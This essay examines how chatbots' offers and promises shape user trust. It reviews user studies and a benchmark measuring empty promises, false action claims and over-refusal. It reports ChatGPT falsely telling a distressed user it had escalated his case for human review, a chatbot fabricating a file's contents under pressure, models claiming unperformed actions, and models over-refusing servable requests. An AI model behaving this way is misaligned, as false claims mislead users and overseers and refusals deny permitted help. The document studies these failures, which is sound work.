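When a chatbot offers the heart valve patient a labelled diagram, he can't look up how often it draws them correctly, so the offer may be his best evidence that it can. No experiment appears to have measured how much people infer from such offers. Related studies suggest that users often think chatbots have abilities they lack, and that users correct this belief after an obvious failure but not after one they never discover.

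Among people, it is sensible to treat an offer as evidence of ability. Someone who can't draw rarely offers to, because the other person might say yes. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 50% chance that his nurse can sketch a heart valve. Suppose also that nurses who can sketch one offer to do so 40% of the time, and nurses who can't offer 2% of the time. If his nurse offers, the chance that she can do it rises to

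(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 95%.

A chatbot that learned to offer diagrams because raters liked replies that ended with such offers might make them equally often with and without an image generator. Its offer would then not be evidence that it can produce a diagram, so the patient's estimate should stay at 50%. If he judged the chatbot as he would judge a nurse, he would be 45 percentage points too confident. These numbers are invented, but in general an offer is evidence of ability only if the chatbot makes it more often when it can deliver.

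### Belief, acceptance and checking

An offer could change what the patient believes the chatbot can do, whether he accepts, and whether he checks the result. A study needs to measure all three, because one can change without the others.

Saying "yes, please" takes almost no effort, so he might accept a diagram that he thinks has only a 10% chance of being right, just to see it. He might also be sure that the chatbot can draw and still decline because he would rather not look at a picture of his operation. Whether he checks the diagram depends partly on how much effort that takes and whether he has something to check it against. If he has no anatomy book, he may distrust the diagram and still not check it.

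Researchers who study automation make a similar distinction. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, follows Lee and See in defining trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. It cites evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty affect how much people rely on AI, but not how much they trust it. It also notes that appropriate reliance is hard to score in health, so its researchers asked people how confident they felt about deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

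Checking has received less attention. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that researchers have tended to assume people check less when they trust more. The work it reviews had not tested this assumption in everyday chatbot use, where people rephrase questions and combine partial answers instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation.

*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) provides the nearest evidence that belief in a chatbot's ability leads people to act on its output. Participants decided whether to approve an expert's view, talked to a chatbot, and then decided again. In each version of the experiment, 38–44% switched from approval to rejection. Of the kinds of trust the researchers measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence significantly predicted reliance after controlling for the first decision. This is fairly weak support, because the result was close to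 the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.04) and participants were not deciding whether to accept an offer.

### What users assume before any offer

Users already have assumptions about what a chatbot can do, and an offer would add to them. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* looked for such assumptions in WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The WildChat chatbot could only read and write text, with no web search, code execution, file uploads or memory between conversations. A user who asked it to read a web page was asking for something the deployment couldn't do.

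The researchers started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code. Language models picked out possible cases, and at least one researcher read each one. After the team removed duplicates and conversations partly in other languages, 754 remained. In 450 of these, the user's request presupposed an ability the chatbot lacked.

The team also searched the chatbot's messages for explicit denials, such as "I cannot" or "I don't have access". They used IP addresses as a rough substitute for users to see who made the same kind of request again in another conversation.

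| What the request assumed | Conversations | Conversations with an explicit denial | Users who asked again in another conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Working as a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Running code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Making pictures, plots, sound or video | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

A few other requests assumed that the chatbot remembered earlier conversations (8), had access to the user's computer (7), knew the latest versions of software (6) or obeyed a command to clear the conversation (5).

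These counts show which mistakes were more common than others, but not how many users made them, because the first screening surely missed some cases. Some users may also have been testing the chatbot. The high rate of denials for pictures is partly due to the labelling rules, which left out users who seemed content with code for drawing a picture.

Some users did not accept it when a chatbot said it could not do something. One asked the chatbot to show the contents of a log file. The chatbot explained that it had no access to such a file and that the file's location was a placeholder from its own example. The user kept asking, and the chatbot eventually invented the contents. Another user spent five turns asking for graphs of stock prices, although the chatbot had said that it could not create images, and finally suggested that it take screenshots of Python's results. When the chatbot declined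 to decode a cipher, a third user replied, "You are able to give the output just give it".

Insisting may be reasonable because, as the study notes, someone who knows that the chatbot makes things up has grounds to doubt its denials too. The user with the log file had some reason to think that insisting had worked. An overreaching offer would make a later denial even less believable. If the chatbot offers the heart valve patient a diagram and then says it can't draw, it has contradicted itself, and he might well keep asking for the diagram.

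Almost all of these users had made the request themselves, so the study mainly shows what people assume when the chatbot has not offered anything. In at least one conversation, the chatbot did offer something it could not do. A user explained that their laptop had died during an earlier conversation about physics, and the chatbot asked, "Would you like to continue our conversation?", although it had no record of that conversation. In a similar case, the chatbot asked a user to attach two files. When the user asked how, it said that it could not receive files.

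### Asking the chatbot whether it is telling the truth

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* gives a much higher figure for false claims about ability. The study used a language model to label 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. On average across the participants, the model marked 36.7% of the chatbot's messages as misrepresenting what the chatbot could do, and every participant had received at least five such messages.

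The true share is probably much lower than 36.7%. The label covers claims of access to private data and promises the chatbot can't keep, but also physical acts in role-play, such as a chatbot describing intimacy as if it had a body. In a check of 20 messages, the language model applied the label to 14, and a majority of human raters agreed on only five of them. If the same proportion held throughout, the share would fall to about 13%, though 14 messages are far too few for a reliable correction.

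The sample is also unusual because all 19 logs contained signs of delusional thinking. The figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for ordinary health questions, but it does show that some people keep talking to a chatbot even as it makes many false claims about its abilities.

The case of Allan Brooks shows how a sceptical user can check such a claim and still not learn the truth. For nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks's belief that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, got Brooks's permission to analyse the transcripts, which run to more than a million words. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes what happened when Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him and told the chatbot that OpenAI needed to know.

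ChatGPT replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks doubted this and asked if it was true. ChatGPT said his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT told him the conversation was marked for human review. OpenAI has since confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't trigger a human review and can't see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation.

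Brooks had asked for the report, so this was not an unprompted offer. The first reply was an empty commitment and the later ones were false action claims. If ChatGPT had offered to escalate the conversation and Brooks had said yes, the exchange could have continued the same way.

Brooks's checks failed because he put his questions to the chatbot that had made the claim. He made progress only when he gave up on ChatGPT and wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, and even then the first replies were generic. An experiment on offers should therefore record both whether people check a result and what they check it against. A patient who asks the chatbot, "Are you sure the labels are right?" has checked in a sense, but the answer may be very weak evidence.

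### When a capable model doesn't help its user

A chatbot can have the ability it implies and still leave the user no better off. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They then chose a level of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Doctors had agreed beforehand on the right level of care for each scenario.

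The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%. People without a chatbot chose the right level of care about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

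Some of the loss occurred before the model answered. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The rest occurred afterwards. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The conditions in participants' final answers were correct only slightly more often, at 38.7%.

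Bean and colleagues neither varied nor counted offers of further output, so the trial can't show whether an offer makes people more trusting. The trial does suggest that a success rate measured without users may be too high for a chatbot that depends on what the user tells it. For example, an accurate diagram of a tissue valve would be wrong for a man who forgot to mention that his is mechanical. And if people struggle to pick the right condition from two or three suggestions, they may also struggle to pick which of several offers is worth accepting.

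An offer to work out how urgent the problem is might even have helped some of these participants, if the chatbot had then asked for the missing details. In seven of the 16 conversations that began with too little information, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. The models also date from 2024, and the participants were imagining an illness, so patients using newer chatbots may do better or worse.

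Participants' explanations of their choices show that people judge a chatbot in different ways. One relied on it because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another seems to have withheld a detail to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. The heart valve patient could similarly ask about a fact he already knows, such as which valve he has, though a right answer would tell him little about the chatbot's drawing.

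### Stated confidence and unprompted suggestions

If an offer included a success rate, the user would know how confident to be, but experiments on stated confidence have had mixed results. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants judged correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Some participants saw an indicator of high or low confidence beside the answers, in one of four formats, such as a percentage or a label. Trust fell by an average of 0.57 after high-confidence answers and 0.41 after low-confidence ones.

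The direction of the difference is surprising, though the difference is very small, at about a ninth of a standard deviation. A confident mistake may reduce trust in a chatbot more than a hesitant one does, but we can't confirm this from averages that combine correct and incorrect answers. Showing a high number beside an answer did not increase trust much in this experiment, although the researchers asked about trust and not about whether people would act on the answer.

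Other experiments suggest that presentation can have larger effects. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews evidence that expressions of uncertainty can change how much people rely on a language model, and that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly. A success rate in an offer might raise trust in the same way. The patient could take "75% of my diagrams are fully correct" as a sign of careful testing and become less cautious, even though the number is a reason to check the diagram.

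The tone of an offer may also affect how users judge it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) gave community health workers in India (ASHAs) chatbots with different styles. On simple questions whose answers the workers already knew, a friendly style seemed to make them agree faster and without reflection. A formal, bureaucratic style slowed them down and improved their judgement of when to trust the chatbot. Closing offers tend to be friendly, so they could encourage the same quick agreement.

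The most relevant experiment on unprompted help comes from programming. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Need Help?*, asked 65 students to spend 20 minutes on coding tasks with an ordinary chatbot and 20 minutes with one that also made suggestions without being asked. Each suggestion appeared as a one-line summary that the student could expand to see the proposed code. The researchers tested three versions of the chatbot that made suggestions.

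| Version | Gain in test cases passed | Students who preferred it to the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the changes | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

Unprompted suggestions can therefore be useful, but too many can annoy people even while improving their work. However, unlike the ordinary chatbot, the others could see the student's code, so some of the gain may have come from that access rather than from the suggestions being unprompted.

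Students clicked "accept" 69 times and "delete" six times. These clicks don't give an acceptance rate, because students could also ignore a suggestion or copy its code without clicking either button. They most often accepted ideas for new features and warnings about hidden bugs, with 18 of each. They accepted only one explanation of existing code and one pointer to documentation. A chart or diagram is more like the suggestions they accepted most often, because it would give the user something new.

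When students explained why they disliked some suggestions, they complained about relevance and never mentioned correctness, although a tutorial had warned them that the suggestions could be wrong. Chen and colleagues think the limited scope of the tasks may explain this. The students could also run the code to check it, but patients can't test a diagram that way. If patients also judge a diagram the chatbot offers by its relevance, they will probably miss errors in it, which matter more.

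### Learning from failures

Users might learn which offers to accept by watching a chatbot succeed and fail, in which case the problem of overreaching offers would partly correct itself. Some evidence supports this. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people worked with an automated system over 40 trials, and their trust at the end depended strongly on how reliable the system had been and less on how trusting they were to begin with.

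The WildChat users seem to have learned something similar about pictures. None of the 62 users who asked for one did so again in a second conversation, whereas 18% of those who asked the chatbot to read a web page tried again. A missing picture is obvious, but a chatbot that can't open a web page can still write a plausible summary of it. Another possible explanation is that people who didn't get their picture stopped using the chatbot. With so few users, the true rate of repeat requests for pictures could be as high as 6%.

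People sometimes draw the wrong conclusion from a visible error. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), participants made predictions with help from an AI system and learned the outcomes. Their trust generally rose as they saw it perform well. When they relied on it and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust dropped on the next task, and so did their accuracy. A patient who receives one garbled diagram from a chatbot might likewise turn down a plain-language summary that it would have written well.

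*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) tested robots that help people with bathing and eating. Trust in the bathing robot fell when it first made mistakes, then rose almost to its original level even though it kept making them. The researchers don't know why, but suggest people may have seen the mistakes as minor.

Failures that users can't see are a more serious problem when the offer is medical. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked repeatedly to an AI adviser. Participants adjusted to the quality of its advice only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, a model that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims had an advantage over false ones only in interactive conversations, and only when the participant was already confident of the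 true answer. A patient who needs a diagram to understand his new valve is unlikely to have that confidence.

According to *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Lu and Yin found that people with limited feedback fall back on rules of thumb, which can make them rely on a system too much or too little. With diagrams, however, the feedback would probably be biased in the chatbot's favour, because a patient is more likely to mistake a wrong diagram for a right one than the reverse.

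If *p* is the share of diagrams that are right and *d* is the share of wrong ones that the patient notices, then the success rate he observes is

1 − *d*(1 − *p*).

Suppose 75% of the diagrams are fully correct, which is roughly what the best generator achieved on exam-style biology drawings, and he notices one in five of the wrong ones. The success rate will look to him like 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 95%. After ten diagrams, there is a 60% chance that he has noticed no errors, although the chance that all ten were right is only about 6%. Using the chatbot more will make him more confident in the mistaken 95% figure. His surgeon might point out an error if he brings a diagram to an appointment, but he has little reason to bring one that looks fine.

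Learning from failure should therefore work quite well against offers of things the deployment can't produce at all, provided the chatbot doesn't fabricate a substitute. It will work much less well against offers of diagrams and charts that the chatbot produces unreliably.

### An experiment with three endings

Researchers could test the effect of an offer by showing people the same answer with different endings. Every participant would read the accurate explanation of heart valve surgery, followed by a randomly chosen ending.

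| Group | End of the answer |
|---|---|
| No offer | The explanation simply stops |
| Plain offer | "Would you like a labelled diagram of the new valve?" |
| Offer with success rate | The same question, followed by "About 75 in 100 of these diagrams have every label right" |

Participants in all three groups could type a reply, so those without an offer could still request a diagram. The researchers would record who accepted or requested one. They would also ask, "Out of 100 diagrams like this from this chatbot, how many would have every label right?" This question could make people more cautious, so half of each group should answer it before replying to the chatbot and half afterwards.

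Everyone should then receive a diagram, whatever they replied. If only those who said yes received one, the groups would no longer be comparable, because people who request a diagram unprompted may know more than people who accept an offer of one. The researchers would give a correct diagram to a random 75% of each group and one with two labels swapped to the rest, so that the stated success rate was true. A link beside each diagram would open a version that surgeons had checked. The researchers would record who opened the link, who asked the chatbot instead, and who noticed the swapped labels. At the end, they would tell everyone which diagrams were wrong.

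Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the offer. If the plain offer raised people's estimates of the chatbot's accuracy, they would be treating it as evidence of ability. If more people got a diagram but their estimates didn't change, the offer would mainly be a convenience or a reminder. An overreaching offer would then do harm by increasing demand for diagrams, rather than by misleading people about the chatbot's ability.

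The difference between the last two groups would show whether stating the success rate helps. The researchers should measure how far each estimate is from 75 rather than how low it is, because some people may start well below 75 and would become more accurate by raising their estimates. They should also measure checking separately, since a stated rate could improve people's estimates without making them more likely to open the link.

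The experiment would need about 385 people per group to have the conventional 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who open the link. The total would be about 1,155 people, slightly fewer than in the UK trial. Detecting the same rise in the share who notice swapped labels would take four times as many, because only a quarter of participants would receive a faulty diagram.

A longer version could give each person several diagrams and tell half of the participants, after each one, whether it was right. The researchers should record whether the first diagram was correct, as *The Decision to Verify* (2026) does for a chatbot's first answer, because an early success or failure may affect how people judge later diagrams. If only the people who received feedback became better at deciding which diagrams to check, we could not expect patients to learn this from ordinary use.

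## How one benchmark measured promises that could not be kept

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues published a benchmark that is the closest existing thing to a measurement of overreaching offers. It tests how chatbots respond when a user asks for something to happen later, such as a reminder the next morning. The researchers counted the replies that promised to do it when the chatbot couldn't. Because the user makes the request in every test, the results can't show how often a chatbot would propose something it cannot produce. But the researchers had to solve much the same problem as anyone who studies offers, which is how to compare a chatbot's words with what its deployment can do.

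The benchmark's software detects offers, but one of its rules is that an offer never counts as empty. A chatbot that can't draw could therefore offer a labelled diagram and pass.

When small models had no tools and no information about their deployment, every promise they would have had to act on without a further message was empty. When Tang and colleagues also counted offers and promises such as "once you send the file, I'll review it", 53.1% of the commitments were empty. The rule had therefore passed nearly half of all the commitments regardless of whether the chatbot had the tools for them.

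### When a promise is empty

A promise is empty if no sequence of actions available to the deployed chatbot could fulfill it at the promised time. An empty promise is impossible to keep from the moment the chatbot makes it, unlike a promise that the chatbot could have kept but broke. A researcher can therefore identify an empty promise from a single reply and a list of the chatbot's tools, without waiting to see what happens.

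Tang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of empty promise. In a *capability failure*, the chatbot has no tool for the action, as when it says "I'll email you the summary" without access to email. In a *temporal failure*, the chatbot will not be running at the promised time and has no way to schedule anything. In an *agentive failure*, it promises that someone else will act ("A colleague will call you back") but has no way to ask that person.

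A chatbot that has the right tool must still use it to keep a promise. If it promises a reminder but never calls the reminder tool, the promise is *unanchored*. If it says it has set a reminder when it hasn't, it has made a false action claim.

Suppose the heart valve patient writes, "Remind me tomorrow morning to take my blood thinner," and the chatbot replies, "I'll remind you tomorrow morning." The classification of that reply depends on which tools the chatbot had and what it did with them.

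| Tools | What the chatbot did | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only replied | Empty (temporal failure) |
| Memory between conversations | Saved a note | Empty (temporal failure) |
| Scheduler | Only replied | Unanchored |
| Scheduler | Created the reminder | Anchored |

The patient sees the same sentence each time, but he gets a reminder only in the last case, so he might miss a dose in the others.

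The benchmark also has labels for replies that don't count as failures. In a *deferral*, the chatbot declines a request that the deployment can't serve, or explains how the user can get the same result, for example with a phone alarm. In an *over-refusal*, it declines a request that the deployment could have served. The *failure rate* is the share of replies with an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false action claim. Tang and colleagues always report over-refusals alongside it, because a chatbot that declined everything would have a failure rate of zero.

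Over-refusal also happens outside the laboratory. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 6,623 reports of failures in Reddit posts about AI agents, which are chatbots and similar systems that carry out tasks with tools. In 204 of the reports (3.1%), the agent had misstated its own tools or abilities. One agent told its user that it couldn't email anyone, although it was connected to Gmail. The 3.1% is not an estimate of how often this happens, because when the researchers surveyed 73 experienced users, the number of Reddit reports of each failure was almost unrelated to the share of users who had experienced it.

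### Five toolsets and 293 requests

Tang and colleagues gave chatbots one of five toolsets. The scheduler, memory and ticket toolsets each added one ability to the basic tools, so the researchers could see which failures each ability removed.

| Toolset | What the chatbot can do | Requests it can fully serve |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Write text | None |
| Basic tools | Also check the time, calculate and search documents | None |
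| Scheduler | Basic tools, plus reminders and scheduled tasks | Reminders, watching for an event, sending something later |
| Memory | Basic tools, plus notes that last between conversations | Remembering something for next time |
| Tickets | Basic tools, plus passing a case to a human team | Having a person call back |

The 293 requests include 93 for reminders and 50 for each of the other four kinds of task. The researchers took 114 from commands to voice assistants and 26 from customer service messages, and wrote the other 153 from templates. They also searched two public collections of chatbot conversations, but after review they rejected every request from both. People in those conversations had asked chatbots to produce text and had hardly ever asked them to act later.

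Each toolset came with two versions of the system prompt. One described the chatbot's role and listed its tools, which is all that most real deployments provide. The other added a few facts about how the chatbot runs, such as "You cannot act between messages or after this conversation ends." The chatbot was either a general assistant or a support agent for a fictional energy company. Combining the five toolsets, two prompt versions and two roles gave 20 conditions.

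Four small open models, Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 14B, answered every request once in every condition, producing 23,440 replies. The researchers ran GPT-6.1 Sol separately and collected another 5,860 replies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes it as nearly as capable as GPT-6 Astra, then the company's strongest model, at a fifth of the price.

### Separating the words from the toolset

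A language model called the detector reads the user's message and the chatbot's reply, including any use of tools. It lists each promise, who is supposed to act and when, and what abilities the promise requires. Tang and colleagues do not show it the chatbot's toolset. If they told it that a chatbot had no scheduler, it might be more likely to label a vague sentence such as "I'll keep that in mind" as a promise. A difference in results between toolsets could then come from the detector instead of the chatbot.

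Fixed rules then check whether the toolset provides the abilities each promise requires. For example, a promise to do something later requires a scheduler, so it counts as a temporal failure if the toolset has none. The benchmark uses a language model to judge a promise only when the required ability is not on a predefined list or the detector's confidence is below 50%.

The rules always produce the same result for the same input, and anyone can inspect them. They also mostly avoid using one language model to judge what another can do. Cheng and colleagues found that models often fail to detect that a tool is missing, so a model used for this check could share the weakness it was supposed to measure.

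Finally, a model judge answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it declines the request or claims an action that no tool performed. A short program combines these answers with the rule results to give each reply one label. GPT-6.1 Sol served as both the detector and the judge.

### How often the models failed

The four small models failed in 45.9% of replies when they acted as a general assistant with no tools and no facts about the deployment. Of all replies, 37.2% contained an empty promise and 8.7% a false action claim. Another 41.2% were deferrals, so the models could decline these requests but did so inconsistently. Qwen3.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 35.5%, and Ministral 3 the highest, at 59.7%.

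The rate depends heavily on what the user asks for. The following figures combine both roles.

| Request | Failure rate, no tools | Failure rate, scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Remember something for next time | 82% | 62% |
| Send something later | 47% | 4% |
| Set a reminder | 28% | 3% |
| Have a person call back | 24% | 14% |
| Watch for an event | 19% | 6% |

A scheduler nearly eliminated the chatbot's failures on requests the scheduler could handle, such as reminders, but most of the failures on memory requests remained. Someone who tested the chatbot only on reminders would wrongly conclude that it was reliable.

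Basic tools reduced the general assistant's failure rate from 45.9% to 32.8%. This 13-point fall is substantial, although Tang and colleagues say the tools barely help. It is also surprising, because a clock and a calculator make none of the requests possible. Perhaps a list of tools gives some models a hint about what is missing. The effect varied by model, with Llama's failure rate falling from 50.2% to 19.5% while Gemma's rose from 38.2% to 47.4%. Adding an unrelated tool to a chatbot can therefore change how often it overpromises, so operators should probably test again when they add one.

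With no tools, the chatbot failed less often as a support agent than as a general assistant (30.6%), but 27.3% of its promises as a support agent were that a colleague or team would act, compared with 1.3% as a general assistant. A hospital's chatbot might similarly promise that a nurse will call.

Models that overpromised without tools were less likely to turn down requests they could serve with a scheduler.

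| Model | Failure rate, no tools | Over-refusal rate, scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 59.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38.2% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35.5% | 15.0% |

Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the figures suggest that small models differ partly in how readily they accept requests. If so, Qwen3.5's lower failure rate is not entirely due to a better grasp of its tools.

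Models that had a scheduler did not call it for 16.4% of the promises that required it. More than half of these cases were in replies that mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder. Excluding those replies, the figure was 7.6%. With the memory toolset, 10.4% of replies falsely claimed to have saved something.

GPT-6.1 Sol did much better. As a general assistant with no tools and no stated facts, it failed in 4.4% of replies (13 of 293) and deferred in 81.6%. It made no false action claims in any condition. When it had a scheduler, it had no over-refusals, so it was not simply more cautious. It set up the task in 34.8% of those replies and asked for a detail first in many others.

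This is good evidence that stronger models can avoid empty promises when a user asks them to do something later, but it provides little information about the outputs they offer. GPT-6.1 Sol could correctly tell the heart valve patient that it can't set a reminder, then offer him a printable medication chart that it can't produce. The benchmark would count that reply as a deferral.

### Three fixes and their costs

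Tang and colleagues tested three ways to reduce failures. The simplest was to add the facts about the deployment to the system prompt. Another was a *capability card*, a set of instructions that names the tool for each kind of later action and forbids the model from promising that action without it. The scheduler version, for instance, lets the model promise a reminder only if it has created one in the same reply. An unconfirmed copy of a ChatGPT system prompt, *GPT-5.2 Thinking*, contains a similar rule against telling users to wait for a result.

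The most expensive fix ran the checker on every reply before the user saw it. If the checker found a failure, the same model rewrote the reply to remove the promise or false claim and say plainly what it couldn't do. The checker flagged 29.2% of replies for rewriting.

The table gives the results for the small models acting as a general assistant. The figures for the card and for rewriting are the rates without a fix plus the changes that Tang and colleagues report.

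| Fix | Failure rate, no tools | Failure rate, scheduler | Over-refusal rate, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Stated facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Detect and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

A paragraph stating when the model would run nearly halved failures when the chatbot had no tools, mostly by replacing promises with deferrals. It did not change the failure rate when the chatbot had a scheduler. The paragraph did not include an instruction to use the scheduler.

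The capability card removed most failures when no tools were available. When the models had a scheduler, the card reduced failures much less, and over-refusals more than doubled. The models began refusing to set reminders that they could have set, even though the card specified which tool to use.

Rewriting had the best results in the table, but it requires checking every reply and generating many of them a second time. With memory, it also raised over-refusals by 5 points. It can't set a missing reminder, because it changes only the text. If the chatbot had a scheduler and failed to use it, the patient would learn that he has no reminder, which is safer than a false promise but less useful than a reminder.

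The researchers also used the same checker to choose which replies to rewrite and to grade the results. If it missed a failure, the model didn't rewrite the reply and the failure wasn't counted. The true failure rates after rewriting are therefore probably somewhat higher than those in the table.

The benchmark does not measure how these fixes affect good offers. Under the rewriting instructions, the new reply must not "promise, offer or imply any action after this reply" unless a tool has already set it up. Most of the capability cards also forbid offers of later action. A model that took these rules literally would stop offering a plain-language summary that it could easily write. This would not raise the over-refusal rate, because the user never asked for the summary.

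### Whether the labels are right

To test the checker, two people labelled 300 replies from the small models without seeing the checker's verdicts. Both labelled the same 100 replies, and on those they agreed almost perfectly about the outcome (0.94 after correction for chance). People can therefore apply the written definitions consistently.

The checker agreed less well with the annotators, at 0.70. It caught 92% of the replies they considered failures, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures (a precision of 0.69). Typically, it flagged an empty promise where the annotators saw a deferral or a clarifying question.

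Tang and colleagues therefore calculated a lower bound for the small models' failure rate. If about 31% of the flagged replies were false alarms, the rate falls from 45.9% to 31.5%. This estimate excludes failures that the checker missed. It also assumes that the checker was about as precise on replies without tools as on the whole sample, which covered all five toolsets.

The choice of requests affects the failure rate even more. With no tools and nothing stated, the small models failed on 51.7% of the template requests, 26.2% of the voice-assistant commands and 12.0% of the customer service messages, with both roles combined. The same correction for false alarms lowers the rate on the voice-assistant commands to 18.0%. The 45.9% figure comes from a mixture in which more than half of the requests were templates, so it is not a good estimate of how often a small chatbot will make an empty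 promise in ordinary use.

GPT-6.1 Sol's 4.4% has a different weakness, because the model judged its own replies and the annotators labelled none of them. Models tend to be lenient with themselves, even on yes-or-no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked models to judge whether programs passed particular tests. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed when GPT-5 had written the program as when an unrelated model had. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% correct, so it rarely made this mistake with other models' programs, which may partly explain why the ratio is so large. On a benchmark of health conversations, GPT-5 overrated its own performance by about 4 points compared with a panel of judges.

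Self-preference is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 4.4% and 45.9%. GPT-6.1 Sol would have failed on about 134 of the 293 requests at the small models' rate, so as the judge it would have had to overlook nine in ten of its own failures. The fixed rules also limit how lenient the judge can be. It could miss a promise, but once the detector had listed one such as "I'll remind you tomorrow", the rules would usually determine whether it was empty. GPT-6.1 Sol's true rate could still be two or three times the reported 4.4%, and human labels for a few hundred of its replies would largely resolve this uncertainty.

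The choice of judge will matter if someone adapts the method to medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, although the answers carried no names. A developer should therefore use a judge from another company, or preferably several. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges reduces this bias but does not remove it.

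### Empty promises in old chat logs

Tang and colleagues also looked for empty promises in WildChat, where versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ran without tools and so could not keep a promise to act later. They excluded conversations in which users had connected the model to software that carried out its commands, which left 49,368 replies.

Because judging every reply would have been expensive, the researchers judged only the 6,569 that contained phrases such as "I'll" or "remind you" and a random sample of 1,994 of the others. They used the sample to estimate how many of the remaining replies contained empty promises. The checker's results implied 2.7 empty promises per 1,000 replies.

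Human reviewers then read 49 of the detected promises and confirmed only seven. Most of the false alarms were either lines in a text the user had requested, such as a story or an email, or descriptions of what the chatbot was about to do in the same reply. The reviewers confirmed only two of nine detected false action claims. After correction for false alarms, the estimate is about 0.39 empty promises per 1,000 replies, though seven confirmed cases are too few for a precise figure. The researchers also don't know how many promises the checker missed.

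When the checker flagged a reply as containing an empty promise, it was right about 69% of the time on the benchmark and 14% of the time on the logs. Writing tasks explain part of the difference, and much of the rest is because empty promises were rare in the logs. Only about 0.4 replies per 1,000 contained one, while the checker raised about 2.3 false alarms per 1,000, so false alarms greatly outnumbered real cases. The same false alarm rate would hardly matter if one reply in three contained an empty promise.

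*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes a common way to reduce false alarms, which is to require a higher score before counting a message. Its model scored each message from 0 to 10 for how well it fitted a category, and the researchers usually counted scores of 7 or more but required at least 9 for some categories. A higher cut-off misses more real cases and doesn't remove errors that the model makes with confidence, so researchers still have to check each category by hand. Across all categories, the model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, yet most of the sampled messages it marked as misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities were false alarms.

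Counting offers raises the same problem. If the heart valve patient asks the chatbot to draft a letter to his employer, and the draft says "I can send you a medical certificate if you need one", the offer is his, but a detector given only that sentence would attribute it to the chatbot.

Empty promises were uncommon in WildChat mainly because few users asked for anything to happen later. But a chatbot can add an offer to any answer, so the low rate doesn't show that overreaching offers are rare.

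### Applying the method to diagrams and charts

The benchmark's main idea also applies well to chatbots' offers. A detector without access to the toolset could list what each offer requires, and fixed rules could check whether the deployment has it. This would find a text-only chatbot's offer of a picture before any patient accepted it.

The software would need some changes. The checker could not pass every offer on the grounds that the chatbot will run again. It would have to compare offers with the toolset, as it does promises. The detector's list of abilities, which covers emailing, phoning and remembering, would also need to include drawing and charting. Having the right tool is sometimes not enough. To chart the patient's blood results, the chatbot needs both charting software and the results, so the rules would have to consider what he has uploaded as well as which tools are connected.

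| Offer | What the rules could check | What they would leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled diagram of the valve | An image generator or drawing software | Whether the anatomy and labels are right |
| Chart of his blood results | Charting software and access to his results | Whether the values, units and calculation are right |
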